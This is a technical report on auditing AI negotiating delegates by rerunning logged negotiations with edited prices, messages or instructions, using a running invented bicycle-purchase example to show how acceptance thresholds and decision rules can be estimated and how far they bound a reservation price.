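# Replaying AI negotiators with changed inputs to reconstruct their decision rules

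## What it means to replay a logged negotiation

An AI delegate is a software agent, usually built on a language model, that negotiates for a user. It trades offers and messages with a counterparty (the person or agent on the other side) and can close a deal within the user's instructions. If a developer keeps a full record of the inputs to the delegate's decisions, anyone with that record can later rerun the delegate from some point in the negotiation, with everything unchanged or one thing changed. An auditor can use these reruns to learn what the delegate would have accepted, and can try to infer its decision rule from the results of many reruns.

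Delegates of this kind have already traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. The company turned each person's answers into instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human signed off on any of them. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models the commercial version, where a consumer or purchasing department has a buying agent search, negotiate and accept offers under a spending cap.

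### The log and the replay

In the usual design, a delegate's memory of the talks is just text. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the interface to its models as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation history with every request. The negotiating agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) also get a fresh prompt each turn, which a program assembles from the whole dialogue, the offer on the table, and an instruction block that depends on the turn number and the state of the offers. Resending the round 3 prompt therefore gives the model the information it had in round 3 and nothing from later rounds.

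The log therefore has to hold more than a transcript. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a tool for recording and rerunning agents, saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision, along with the model version and the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Even then, if the delegate looked up bicycle prices online halfway through and the log did not capture the result, a rerun may find different prices.

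What a log records also depends on the program that extracts a decision from the model's text. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, describes logs in which the program filled in a default label whenever it found no valid decision, and the records do not distinguish these defaults from real answers. A negotiation log with the same flaw could list a garbled reply as a refusal.

Engineers use "replay" in two senses. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), it means playing back stored model responses without calling the model again, which rebuilds the same state every time. This is a good way to check what happened, but it cannot show what the delegate would have done in other circumstances. In this report, a replay means running the delegate again from a point in the log. *AgentRewind* (2026) combines the two by taking the steps before a checkpoint from the record, making one real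 model call at the checkpoint, and running everything after that live. A control replay changes nothing and measures how much the delegate varies by chance.

Human negotiators can't be replayed this way, because a person who haggled over a bicycle yesterday remembers it and can't be reset. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) lists running several copies of an agent and erasing its memory among the things people can do with an AI that have no everyday human counterpart. An ordinary negotiation shows only one outcome. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this limit for household-task agents by branching two runs from the same saved state, one with an intervention and one without.

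Experimental economists have a partial substitute for replay when the negotiators are people. In the strategy method, each participant states in advance a response to every move the other side might make. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons between this method and ordinary play. Sixteen found no difference, four found one and nine gave mixed results. The methods differed more noticeably on punishment. In one experiment, 42% of players paid a small cost to punish a selfish move that had actually happened, but none committed to doing so beforehand. Turning down a stingy offer out of annoyance is similar, so the strategy method may wrongly predict some of the refusals that matter in bargaining. A replayed delegate receives the changed offer in the same form as the original, so it isn't answering a hypothetical question.

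### A bicycle log

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a user tells a delegate to buy a used bicycle for no more than $100 and to finish within five rounds. In each round, the seller names a price, and the delegate accepts, makes a counter-offer or leaves.

| Round | Seller asks | Delegate replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110 | offers $60 |
| 2 | $98 | offers $68 |
| 3 | $90 | offers $75 |
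| 4 | $80 | accepts |

The delegate refused $98 and $90, although its instructions allowed both. Someone who saw only the offers and assumed each refused price was above the limit would place the limit between $80 and $90, at least $10 too low.

*BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) separates a "tactical no", which turns down an offer in the hope of a better one, from a "final no", which ends the matter. Between them is a "no to re-set", where a party holds off to improve its alternatives or worsen the other side's. All three can look the same in a log. Real delegates also refuse tactically. One agent in Anthropic's market advertised that it had up to $100 for a bike, countered an asking price of around $75 with $55, and settled at $65.

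### Limits, thresholds and rules

Several quantities are easy to run together here, and most of the later argument depends on keeping them apart.

A party's *reservation price* is the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. The *reservation point* entry from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation defines it as the point at which a party is indifferent between accepting a deal and pursuing its best alternative. If the user could get an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $115 with no extra trouble, the user's reservation price is about $115.

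The *instructed limit* is the worst price the user told the delegate it may accept, in this case $100. The two numbers may differ because people round down, keep a margin, or have not thought much about their limit. The interviews used to set up Anthropic's agents took less than ten minutes.

The *acceptance threshold* is the price at which the delegate, at a given point in the talks, accepts half the time. It can change from round to round while the limit stays fixed. The *concession strategy* is the rule by which a party changes its own offers over time and in response to the other side. The *decision rule* includes all of these and is the full mapping from what the delegate has seen to whether it accepts, rejects, counters or leaves.

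In a negotiator with hand-written rules, one can point to each piece separately. de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, ran a tournament of negotiating programs in a simulated freight market. Their simplest program has a hard limit L that it may never cross, a target price G, and a threshold that moves from near the target towards the limit as turns run out. Written for a buyer, the threshold at turn τ of T is

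θ(τ) = R − (R − G)(1 − τ/T)^γ, with R = L − f(L − G),

where f sets a cushion that keeps the threshold short of the hard limit and γ sets the shape of the curve. On its last turn the program drops the threshold and takes any price within L.

For the bicycle, with L = 100, G = 60, f = ¼, five turns and, for easy arithmetic, a straight line (γ = 1), the formula gives thresholds of $66, $72, $78 and $84 in the first four rounds. In round 5 the delegate would pay anything up to $100. This delegate refuses $110, $98 and $90 and accepts $80, exactly as in the log, but so does a delegate with a fixed threshold of $85. If the seller asked $82 in round 3, the delegate with the fixed threshold would accept and the one with the rising threshold would refuse. The seller never asked that, so we can't tell from the log which rule the delegate used, but we might be able to from a replay.

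(In a coded rule, acceptance switches from never to always at the threshold. A language model may answer the same price differently on different runs, hence "half the time" in the definition.)

The counter-offers are just as ambiguous. The program of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues starts from a fixed opening offer and concedes in steps that shrink by a constant ratio. The bicycle delegate raised its offer by $8 and then by $7. Those raises fit a ratio of 7/8, which would have made its next offer about $81. They also fit a delegate that makes bigger concessions when the seller does, since the seller had come down by $12 and then by $8.

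### Three kinds of edit

An *edit* is the one change an investigator makes before a replay. It can alter an offer, a counterparty message or a user instruction.

Editing an offer means changing only the price, such as having the seller ask $82 in round 3 instead of $90. The replay then tests how the delegate's answer depends on price at that point in the talks. Threshold estimation is based on repeating this replay over a range of prices. If the seller's message also mentions the price, the investigator has to change it there too, or the delegate will see two different prices.

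An edit to a counterparty message keeps the price at $90 but changes the words around it, for example by having the seller add that another buyer is coming at six. This tests whether the delegate responds to anything besides the numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, did this outside bargaining, with AI players in Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. They saved 30 games at the start of each day, reworded one player's statements while checking that the content stayed the same, and replayed the day alongside unedited controls. Over 4,335 replays, making the language simpler or richer, or changing its politeness, did not alter how much other players trusted the speaker. Checking the content is a large part of the work, because a rewrite that makes the seller sound more desperate changes more than the tone.

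To test how the user's wishes enter the decision rule, an investigator could edit the user instruction to lower the limit from $100 to $85, or to say that the user needs the bicycle tonight. The investigator must also choose where to restart. If the replay starts at round 3, the transcript still contains the delegate's offers of $60 and $68, which it made under the old instruction. Restarting at round 1 lets the delegate make new offers, but the talks may then never reach the situation recorded in round 3.

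### Three ways to continue

After the edit, the investigator has to decide what happens once the delegate has replied.

The simplest choice is to stop the replay after the delegate's next move, which requires no assumption about how the seller would have reacted. The replay shows what the delegate does at that point, given this history and this change, but not how the rest of the talks would have gone.

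A replay can also continue with the counterparty's recorded messages. This shows how the delegate's later offers would change if the seller behaved exactly as before, which is useful for studying a concession strategy. But once the delegate's offers differ from those in the log, the recorded replies may no longer make sense. Suppose an edit in round 2 leads the delegate to offer $82. A real seller would probably accept, but the recorded seller still asks for $90 in round 3 and then $80 in round 4, which is less than the delegate has already offered.

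Developers of self-driving cars met the same difficulty. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that can move the surrounding traffic exactly as it was recorded on a real drive. The simulation quickly diverges if the planning software acts differently from the recorded driver. An earlier paper on the same benchmark, *NuPlan* (2021), attributes the vast majority of interventions in such simulations to unresponsive traffic, with recorded vehicles running into the simulated car. Replays of recorded bargaining messages need a similar warning, and Khatchadourian asks for an explicit rule for cases the record does not cover. One workable rule would be to end the replay at the first recorded message that no longer makes sense.

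The remaining choice is to continue the negotiation against a live or simulated counterparty. Only this kind of replay tests how the negotiation would have ended, and the result depends on the counterparty as much as on the delegate. If the seller was also an AI agent and the log covers both sides, the investigator can restart both agents. A human seller remembers the original negotiation, so the investigator has to use a simulation instead.

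A researcher can write the stand-in's rules by hand or build the stand-in from the record. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses handwritten rules: its simulated counterparty has its own reservation price, a formula for how likely it is to accept, and rules for walking away and making counter-offers. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) used records of people working with coding agents, extracting what each user wanted and under what conditions they raised or dropped a request. A model judge compared the simulated replies with the real ones and scored their similarity at 53.2 out of 100, the highest of the simulators tested. That is a rough likeness, and the test did not include haggling. A simulated seller can show how the delegate fares against that simulation, but not whether the real seller would have held out for $85.

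Running a whole negotiation again from the start differs from all of these. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel, and the same two people's agents traded the same broken folding bike for $65 when a stronger model was selling and $38 when a weaker one was. The runs shared no history beyond the users' instructions, so we can't tell from this one pair of sales how much of the gap came from the model and how much from chance or other events in each market.

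### Where opinions divide

There are four views of what replays can reveal. The most hopeful is that enough replays recover the delegate's decision rule. A more cautious view is that they only bound the underlying value, because a refusal also reflects the delegate's continuation value, which is what it expects to gain by continuing to bargain. A third view is that an audit doesn't need the rule, only counterfactual explanations, each stating the smallest change to the input that would have changed a decision. The fourth is that one should skip replay and either ask the delegate or write its rule in code. These views differ on whether a delegate has a stable acceptance threshold, how changed instructions affect that threshold, and whether a replay isolates the effect of an edit from everything else that varies between runs.

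## The case that replay can recover a delegate's decision rule

At each point in a negotiation, a language-model delegate receives text and produces a reply. If the model and its settings stay fixed, the text determines the probability of each possible reply. The decision rule is this function from text to reply probabilities. An investigator who can submit any text any number of times can estimate the probabilities for that text as accurately as needed. Unlike a human bargainer, a restarted delegate has no memory of earlier replays, so every replay takes place under the same conditions. On this view, recovering the rule depends only on how many replays the investigator can run.

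The claim is about the delegate's behaviour, so a recovered threshold need not be its reservation price. A delegate may refuse an acceptable price to try to get a better one.

### Cross-examining a program

The idea of questioning a program after the event is most fully developed for self-driving cars. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) propose treating a decision-making program the way courts treat a human driver. Nobody can replay a driver's thoughts at a trial, so lawyers question the driver, and the court settles on an account of the driver's intention that fits the facts. Judson and colleagues leave open whether a program can have intentions, and look only at whether its behaviour is consistent with a given purpose.

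The investigator, perhaps a lawyer or a regulator, begins with the program's log and picks the critical moment. From there the work is a loop of queries, which come in three kinds:

- A factual query checks whether the program did a certain thing given the recorded inputs.
- A "might" query changes some inputs, or lets them range over many values, and checks whether the program would have done a certain thing in at least one of the resulting situations.
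- A "would" query checks whether it would have done so in all of them.

The investigator adds each answer to a list of established facts. When a "might" query succeeds or a "would" query fails, the investigator also gets a concrete example, such as a position of the other car that would have made this one stop. The investigator uses the answers to choose the next query, and decides when to stop asking and what the facts imply about responsibility.

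Two techniques from software verification produce the answers. *Symbolic execution* runs a program with symbols in place of some of its input values. When the program reaches a branch, the tool follows each possible side and records the condition for taking it. The result is a list of paths, each with its input conditions and the resulting action. A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver takes a logical formula, which may include arithmetic, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. For a "would" query, the solver looks for a permitted situation in which the program acts differently. If none exists, the answer holds for every permitted situation.

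For example, the coded bicycle delegate's rising threshold is $78 in round 3. Symbolic execution with an unknown price p finds two paths: accept if p ≤ 78, and refuse if p > 78. To check whether the delegate might have accepted more than $80 in that round, the solver looks for a price that is both above 80 and at most 78. No such price exists, so the investigator can rule this out without running a replay.

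Judson and colleagues tested their method on a simulated crash. A car without the right of way enters an intersection while another car is signalling a right turn, but the other car drives straight on and they collide. They trained three versions of the first car's decision model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. They penalised the "standard" car heavily for crashes but also rewarded it for speed. They rewarded the "impatient" car only for speed, and the "pathological" car mainly for crashing. All three drive into the intersection in the recorded situation, so the log fits all three models, much as the bicycle log fits several rules.

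| Query | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | yes | yes | yes |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car signalled? | no | yes | yes |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car signalled, and wherever that car stood within a set range? | no | yes | no |

The standard car relied on the turn signal, since a different signal could have kept it still. The impatient car would have gone in regardless. The pathological car ignored the signal but held back when the other car was in some positions, which is consistent with waiting to bait it into a collision.

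The first query took about 4 seconds and the second about 8. The third took between 166 and 220 seconds, because letting the position vary raised the number of paths from 3 to 19. So even with proofs, the time needed rises quickly as more inputs vary.

In a second case, Judson and colleagues examined a program that classified people's health risk. It was written for kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. The decision model was correct, so testing it alone would have missed the fault. A negotiating delegate also includes code that assembles the prompt and extracts the decision, so an investigator should replay the whole program, not just the model call.

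### From proofs to samples

Judson and colleagues assume a deterministic program and leave deep neural networks to future work. A later description of the same tool, *soid* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2024), still lists such networks as a possible extension.

This method is hard to apply to language models. No line of a model's code compares the price with 78. If the model makes such a comparison at all, it does so through billions of multiplications and additions, so symbolic execution has no short list of branches to follow. Most delegates also choose their words with some randomness, which may remain even with the randomness setting at zero, as Li and colleagues note of the model in their replayed games.

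An investigator can still run the model on any chosen input, but each run samples only one point. Suppose a delegate refuses $90 in all 20 replays. Its true acceptance rate at $90 could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The refusals also don't show how it would respond to $91, unless one assumes that a delegate refusing one price would refuse all higher ones. An SMT proof would cover the whole range of prices.

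For a delegate that follows coded rules, replay comes close to certainty. Srivastava and Aglan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, built a rule-based agent for a competition in which people, language-model agents and simple programs bargain with one another. They froze the agent's code, then reran every deterministic decision it logged from that point on, and 139,071 of 139,072 moves matched to the cent. The exception was an acceptance that depended on a table of past results, which had changed between the game and the replay while the rule stayed the same.

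### Finding one threshold

To find the threshold in round 3 of the bicycle log, the investigator replaces the seller's $90 with a different price in each replay, stops after the delegate's next move, and records whether the delegate accepts.

An investigator who changes the price must also recalculate everything in the prompt that was computed from it, such as any line on how far the bicycle seller has come down. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) used this kind of replay on a language model that adjusts neural operators, which are networks trained to approximate the solutions of physical equations. The researchers rebuilt the prompt that preceded a logged decision, edited the record of past results, recalculated the summaries based on that record, and had the model generate only the next proposal.

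Suppose first that the delegate is deterministic, would accept $0 and refuse $100, and, if it accepts a price, also accepts every lower one. The quickest method is bisection, which tries the middle of the remaining range and discards the half that the answer rules out. A delegate whose highest acceptable price is $81 accepts $50 and $75, refuses $87, accepts $81, and refuses $84 and $82, so six replays find its threshold. Finding any whole-dollar threshold between $0 and $100 takes at most seven replays, because seven halvings shrink a range of $100 to less than a dollar. Finding the threshold to the cent takes at most 14.

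Bisection works only if the delegate's decision changes at only one price. A delegate might also refuse $5 because a bicycle that cheap is probably stolen, and a search that starts at $50 and moves up would miss this. A few replays at widely spaced prices are an easy way to check for such cases.

Chance variation is a bigger problem, because bisection never revisits a discarded half. If the delegate usually accepts $75 but happens to refuse it in the one replay at that price, the search ends somewhere below $75. The investigator therefore needs to run many replays at each price in a grid. The counts below are invented and assume 20 replays of round 3 at each price.

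| Seller asks | Accepted, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| $72 | 19 |
| $75 | 18 |
| $78 | 15 |
| $81 | 10 |
| $84 | 5 |
| $87 | 2 |
| $90 | 1 |

The next step is to fit a curve that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the price rises:

P(accept at p) = 1/(1 + exp((p − θ)/s))

Here θ is the threshold, where the formula gives one half. The larger s is, the wider the range over which the delegate sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the θ and s that make the observed counts most probable, which here are θ = 81 and s ≈ 2.9. With these values, the delegate accepts 95% of the time at about $73 and 5% at about $89.

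The standard error of an acceptance rate near the threshold is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of replays. That is about 0.11 with 20 replays and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many replays. The threshold is estimated more precisely than any single rate because all 140 replays contribute to it. Its standard error is about $0.67, which gives a 95% interval of roughly $79.70 to $82.30.

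That is precise enough to rule out both coded rules that fitted the original log, which had round 3 thresholds of $78 and $85. A single replay at $82 could not have shown this, because the fitted curve puts the chance of acceptance there at 41%. Bisection is also risky with a variable delegate. The curve gives an 11% chance of refusal at $75, and a refusal there would send the search permanently into the wrong half.

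Researchers have used the same approach to measure how models and people respond to offers and stimuli. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had a model play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. They ran each configuration 100 times and defined the threshold as the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, presented every model with the same schedule of nine offers, with 20 games each, so the decisions each model faced did not depend on what its opponents would have offered. A replay grid has the same advantage over a log, which contains only the offers that opponents actually made.

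One problem with the smooth curve is that some refusals have nothing to do with price, as when the delegate misreads the message or returns a garbled reply. If that happens 5% of the time even at $40, the fit will make s too large and the delegate will look more hesitant than it is. Psychologists who measure perception have the same problem with inattentive subjects. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes their usual remedy, which is to add two lapse rates to the formula so that the curve can level off above 0 and below 1.

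The second problem is that acceptance can jump at a particular number. In one set of Srivastava and Aglan's games, opponents accepted offers of 48% of the pot 61% of the time, but offers of exactly half 83% of the time. No gentle slope fits that jump, and they warn that their smooth model is least reliable just below an even split. A bicycle delegate might likewise treat $80 as special, and the grid above would miss it because it skips from $78 to $81.

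### Mapping more of the rule

A threshold in one round is a small part of a decision rule. The same replays also produce counter-offers whenever the delegate refuses, and these can reveal its concession strategy. From the bicycle log alone, the investigator couldn't tell whether the delegate was shrinking its raises on a fixed schedule or responding to the seller's concessions. To find out, the investigator can edit the seller's round 3 price from $90 to $97, so that the seller has come down by only $1. A delegate with a fixed schedule still offers $75, while one that matches the seller's concessions offers little more than its previous $68.

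Mapping the rule more fully means repeating the price grid for other rounds, messages and histories. The number of replays equals the number of prices times the number of rounds times the number of messages times the number of histories.

| What the map covers | Situations | At 20 replays each | At 100 replays each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven prices in round 3 | 7 | 140 | 700 |
| The same prices in all five rounds | 35 | 700 | 3,500 |
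| Also ten versions of the seller's message | 350 | 7,000 | 35,000 |
| Also ten histories of earlier offers | 3,500 | 70,000 | 350,000 |

At an assumed cent per replay, the 7,000 replays in the third row cost $70. That is too much for a dispute over one bicycle but trivial for a company that runs the same delegate in a million purchases. But ten histories are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If each of the seller's first two asking prices could be any whole-dollar amount from $90 to $119, round 3 alone would have 900 possible histories. The seller's messages are free text, so no one could list them all.

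Unlimited replays therefore let an investigator map any chosen part of the delegate's decision rule as accurately as they want, but not the whole rule. Inferring what the delegate would do between the tested points requires assuming that it behaves similarly in similar situations.

An investigator can reduce the number of replays needed within the chosen part. A replay near the threshold gives more information about θ than one far from it. In the invented example, a replay at $81 gives about six times as much as one at $72 or $90. The investigator can therefore locate the threshold roughly with a few replays and then concentrate on the prices around it. Fitting one model to the whole map, with θ rising by some amount per round and shifting by some amount for each message, also helps because replays in one round then improve the estimate for another.

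A further saving is to replay only a random part of the map. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, developed a method of this kind for agents that answer questions by searching documents. They wanted to know how much each of an agent's decisions had contributed to the final answer, but replaying all of them was too expensive. Their method predicts a value for every decision, replays a random selection, and corrects the predictions with the results:

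corrected value = d + (S/q)(D − d)

Here d is the prediction, D is the replay result, q is the probability of choosing this case for replay, and S is 1 if the case was chosen and 0 otherwise. In the bicycle example, suppose a model predicts an acceptance rate of 0.30 for one situation, the investigator replays a random tenth of all situations, and replaying this one gives 0.40. The corrected value is 0.30 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.30, which is impossible for an acceptance rate. Averages over the map are still right in expectation, because the large corrections to the few replayed cases make up for the missing corrections to the rest. In a test environment where they could calculate the true values, Meng and colleagues cut the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067, though individual corrections remained noisy. The method is therefore suitable for finding how often a delegate accepts across many situations,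 but not what it would have done in one disputed round.

### A readable rule and how to test it

A table of 350 acceptance rates is not much use to the person who owns the delegate. The investigator would like to condense it into a sentence, for example: accept up to $69 plus $4 for each round, and $3 more if the seller mentions another buyer. (This rule is also invented. It gives $81 in round 3.)

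A language model can write such summaries. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and improve programs, to write programs that imitate how people and models play a strategic game. These programs matched the players' behaviour better than standard behavioural models did. The researchers then compared the simplest of the best programs and concluded that the strongest language models win more because they model their opponent in a more complex way. A rule describing a delegate that does the same would need several terms for the seller's past behaviour.

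A rule can fit the replays it came from and fail elsewhere. An investigator can check for this by setting some replays aside before fitting and seeing how well the rule predicts them. Holding back a whole round is a harder test than holding back a random fifth of all replays, which only tests the rule in situations it has already covered. For example, the invented rule, fitted to rounds 1 to 4, predicts a threshold of $89 in round 5. If the delegate takes anything within its limit at the deadline, it would accept $99, and the replays from round 5 would reveal the mistake.

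Because the delegate's decisions are partly random, it is better to score the fitted curve by comparing predicted and observed acceptance rates than by counting correct predictions of individual replays. Even if the curve for round 3 were exactly right, someone who knew it would predict only about 81% of individual replays on that grid correctly. The curve predicts 59% acceptance at $80, for example. With 20 held-back replays at that price, an observed rate from about 37% to 80% would be compatible with the prediction. With 100 replays, the range narrows to about 49% to 69%.

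The rule should also predict better than a trivial alternative. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) describes a bargaining agent that has a logistic model of whether its opponents will accept an offer. The agent may use the model only if it predicts acceptances in later games better than a constant guess does, and only if the predicted chance of acceptance falls as the agent asks for a larger share.

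Evidence from outside negotiation suggests that this kind of reconstruction can work well. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra access to 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. It could submit patient data and see only the predictions, and it then wrote a formula to imitate each model. On patients from a later period than the training data, the formulas accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. Liu and Yang had also planted a flaw in 24 of the models, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs.

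However, the formulas were long, with a median of 128 terms. An analyst's 42-term version did slightly worse, at 95.9%, and even 42 terms are more than most people could take in. The auditor also reported many other problems, and 60% of the checkable reports failed a check against the model. Most of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. An investigator who asks a language model to summarise a delegate's replays should test every claim in the summary with new replays.

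Liu and Yang's auditor also had an easier task, because each query returned a precise numerical score and the models were deterministic. A replay of a delegate returns one acceptance or refusal, and estimating the acceptance rate at one price to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 replays.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, come closer to the delegate's case because they studied language models that give yes-or-no answers. They trained 720 copies of a small model to follow hidden decision rules, each of which used between one and four of ten input fields. An auditing model received ten randomly chosen inputs with their answers and wrote down a rule in words, and a second model applied that rule to predict the answers for the other 90 inputs. When the studied model gave no explanation or a misleading one, information about its internal workings made these predictions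 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate. Ten random queries therefore had not fully revealed the rules, which is not surprising because a rule with four fields can contain 15 separate tests. An investigator with a replayable log can run thousands of queries and choose each one based on the previous results.

Short rules may also be least accurate on the decisions that an audit most needs to explain. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts compact rules from language models trained to classify text, using their internal activity as well as their outputs. With only two variables, its rules matched the classifiers on 81.1% of new examples, averaged over six tasks. They matched on only 66.2% of the examples that the classifier got wrong. If the same holds for delegates, a short rule could describe the sensible decisions well but miss the odd ones that led someone to open the log, such as an acceptance at $97.

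### How much of this exists

No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure on a negotiating delegate, from replaying a logged round over a grid of prices to testing a readable rule on held-back replays. Researchers have tried the parts separately, mostly on other kinds of systems.

Srivastava and Aglan come nearest to recovering a decision rule. Besides replaying their own agent, they estimated its opponents' acceptance thresholds from logs, because they could not rerun the opponents. In each game, the threshold had to lie above the largest share the opponent had rejected and no higher than the smallest share it had accepted. Among 19,454 opponents that had both accepted and rejected offers, 93.1% were consistent with a single threshold for the whole game. This is encouraging for the search for simple rules, although many games offered only a few chances to contradict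 a single threshold.

They then fitted a logistic model in which the threshold depends on the situation, including the opponent's type and how much value the opponent's share lost with each round of delay. For one kind of opponent, the median threshold was just over half the pot when the opponent's share kept its value, and 28% when the share lost a fifth of its value each round. On games not used in the fit, the model's prediction error was 12% to 14% lower than that of a model that ignored the situation.

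Srivastava and Aglan also used the reconstructed opponents to predict the effect of a change in their agent's play. They had already tried the change in live games, where opening with an even split and accepting low offers early lowered the agent's rating by about 188 points per game. Against the reconstructed opponents, the same change lowered it by between 356 and 379 points, which is the right direction but about double the size. Some of that error may come from the simulation, since the reconstructed opponents repeated their recorded offers instead of reacting. Even so, a model of thresholds can predict held-back decisions well and still be far off about how a whole negotiation would have gone.

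## The case that replay bounds a reservation price without revealing it

The round 3 replays put the bicycle delegate's acceptance threshold at about $81, although its instructions allowed it to pay $100. Bargaining economists would expect such a gap. A buyer who refuses $85 may think the bicycle is worth less than that, or may think it is worth $100 and expect the seller to come down to $80. The threshold combines the buyer's reservation price with the buyer's patience and beliefs about the seller. Running more replays measures the threshold more precisely, but doesn't necessarily separate these factors.

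### Why a buyer refuses acceptable prices

Let v be the buyer's reservation price. A buyer who accepts a price p gains v − p compared with having no deal. A buyer who refuses keeps the talks going and expects some gain V from the next round. Later gains are worth less, so the buyer multiplies V by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. The product δV is the continuation value, and the buyer accepts if

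v − p ≥ δV.

The acceptance threshold is therefore v − δV. Since the buyer can always leave with nothing, V is never negative, and the threshold is never above v. This is the sense in which a threshold bounds a buyer's reservation price from below. (A seller's threshold bounds the seller's reservation price from above.)

Suppose the bicycle delegate acts as though v is $100, its instructed limit, and expects to buy at $80 in the next round. Then V is $20. With δ = 0.95, the continuation value is $19, so the delegate accepts any price up to $81. An investigator who replays round 3 will find that $81 cutoff rather than the $100 limit.

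If the buyer expects to trade in the next round at a price m, the formula becomes

threshold = (1 − δ)v + δm.

With δ = 0.95, the expected price gets 95% of the weight and the buyer's own reservation price gets 5%. Many different buyers therefore have a threshold of $81.

| Reservation price v | Discount factor δ | Expected next price m | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $81 | any | $81 (no gain from waiting) | $81 |
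| $85 | 0.80 | $80 | $81 |
| $90 | 0.90 | $80 | $81 |
| $100 | 0.95 | $80 | $81 |
| $120 | 0.975 | $80 | $81 |

An investigator who knew δ and m could solve for v, but with δ = 0.95, every dollar of error in the threshold becomes $20 of error in v. The 140 replays in the earlier example gave a 95% interval of $79.70 to $82.30 for the threshold, which translates to an interval of $74 to $126 for v. The estimate of v is almost as sensitive to the delegate's beliefs. If the delegate expected a price of $81 instead of $80, the same threshold would imply a reservation price of $81 instead of $100.

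The discount factor is ambiguous. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) notes that discounting by δ has the same effect on a negotiator as a 1 − δ chance each round that the other side walks away. A δ of 0.95 could mean that the delegate dislikes delay, or that it sees a 5% risk of losing the bicycle. If an edited message from the seller adds that another buyer is coming at six, and the delegate now puts that risk at 30%, its threshold rises to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = $86. The delegate will now pay $5 more in this round, but its reservation price hasn't changed.

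Measuring the threshold in more rounds doesn't reveal the reservation price, because the delegate may expect a different next price in each round. Thresholds from three rounds give three equations with five unknowns: v, δ and three expected prices. Each further round adds one equation and one unknown. To solve for v, the investigator has to assume something about how the delegate's expectations change, for example that it expects the seller to keep conceding at the same rate.

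### Replaying the last round

The natural reply is to replay the last round. There is nothing left to wait for, so V is zero and the threshold equals v.

The bicycle delegate had five rounds but closed the deal in the fourth, so the log contains no fifth round to replay. The investigator has to create one, perhaps by raising the seller's round 4 price to $95, letting the delegate refuse it, and then running round 5 at a range of seller prices. If the delegate accepts $99 in round 5, its earlier refusals at $85 or $90 were tactical. This is a fairly clean test, since the five-round deadline was in the instructions from the start. Its main weakness is that the delegate reaches round 5 through a history that never happened.

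Even a perfect last-round replay can't recover a reservation price above the instructed limit. If the user's reservation price is $115 but the instructed limit is $100, an obedient delegate still stops at $100. The $115 figure isn't in the log because the delegate never had it.

Many negotiations also have no fixed deadline. The investigator then has to announce one, for example by having the seller say that $90 is a final offer. But this is also an edit, and it may not bring the continuation value to zero, because buyers often hear "final" offers that turn out not to be final. A delegate that thinks there is a 50% chance that this offer is final still has half of its $19 continuation value, so its threshold is $90.50. The investigator would see the same behaviour from a delegate with a reservation price of $90.50 that believed the seller completely.

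The announcement may also change how the delegate assesses the seller, or cause a refusal unrelated to price. Shortening the deadline in the user's instructions avoids the problem of the seller's credibility, but the delegate may infer that the user is in a hurry. Last-round replays are therefore most informative when the original log already contains a firm deadline.

### What eBay's records establish

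Economists who study human bargainers have had to work out what can be learned from recorded offers and refusals alone about how much each side values a good. Freyberger and Larsen (2025), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied price negotiations on eBay, where a buyer can respond to a seller's posted price with a lower offer. A 2024 draft of the paper describes data on 12,012 negotiations over 36 products, in which each side could make up to three offers.

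Freyberger and Larsen bounded buyers' and sellers' values without assuming any particular theory of bargaining. They started from a very weak assumption, added stronger ones, and at each step calculated the tightest bounds that the records could support.

The weak assumption is that nobody accepts or proposes a price worse than their own value, or walks away from one that is better. The highest price that a buyer offers or accepts is then a lower bound on the buyer's value. A price is an upper bound only if the buyer walks away from it, not if the buyer refuses it and makes a counter-offer.

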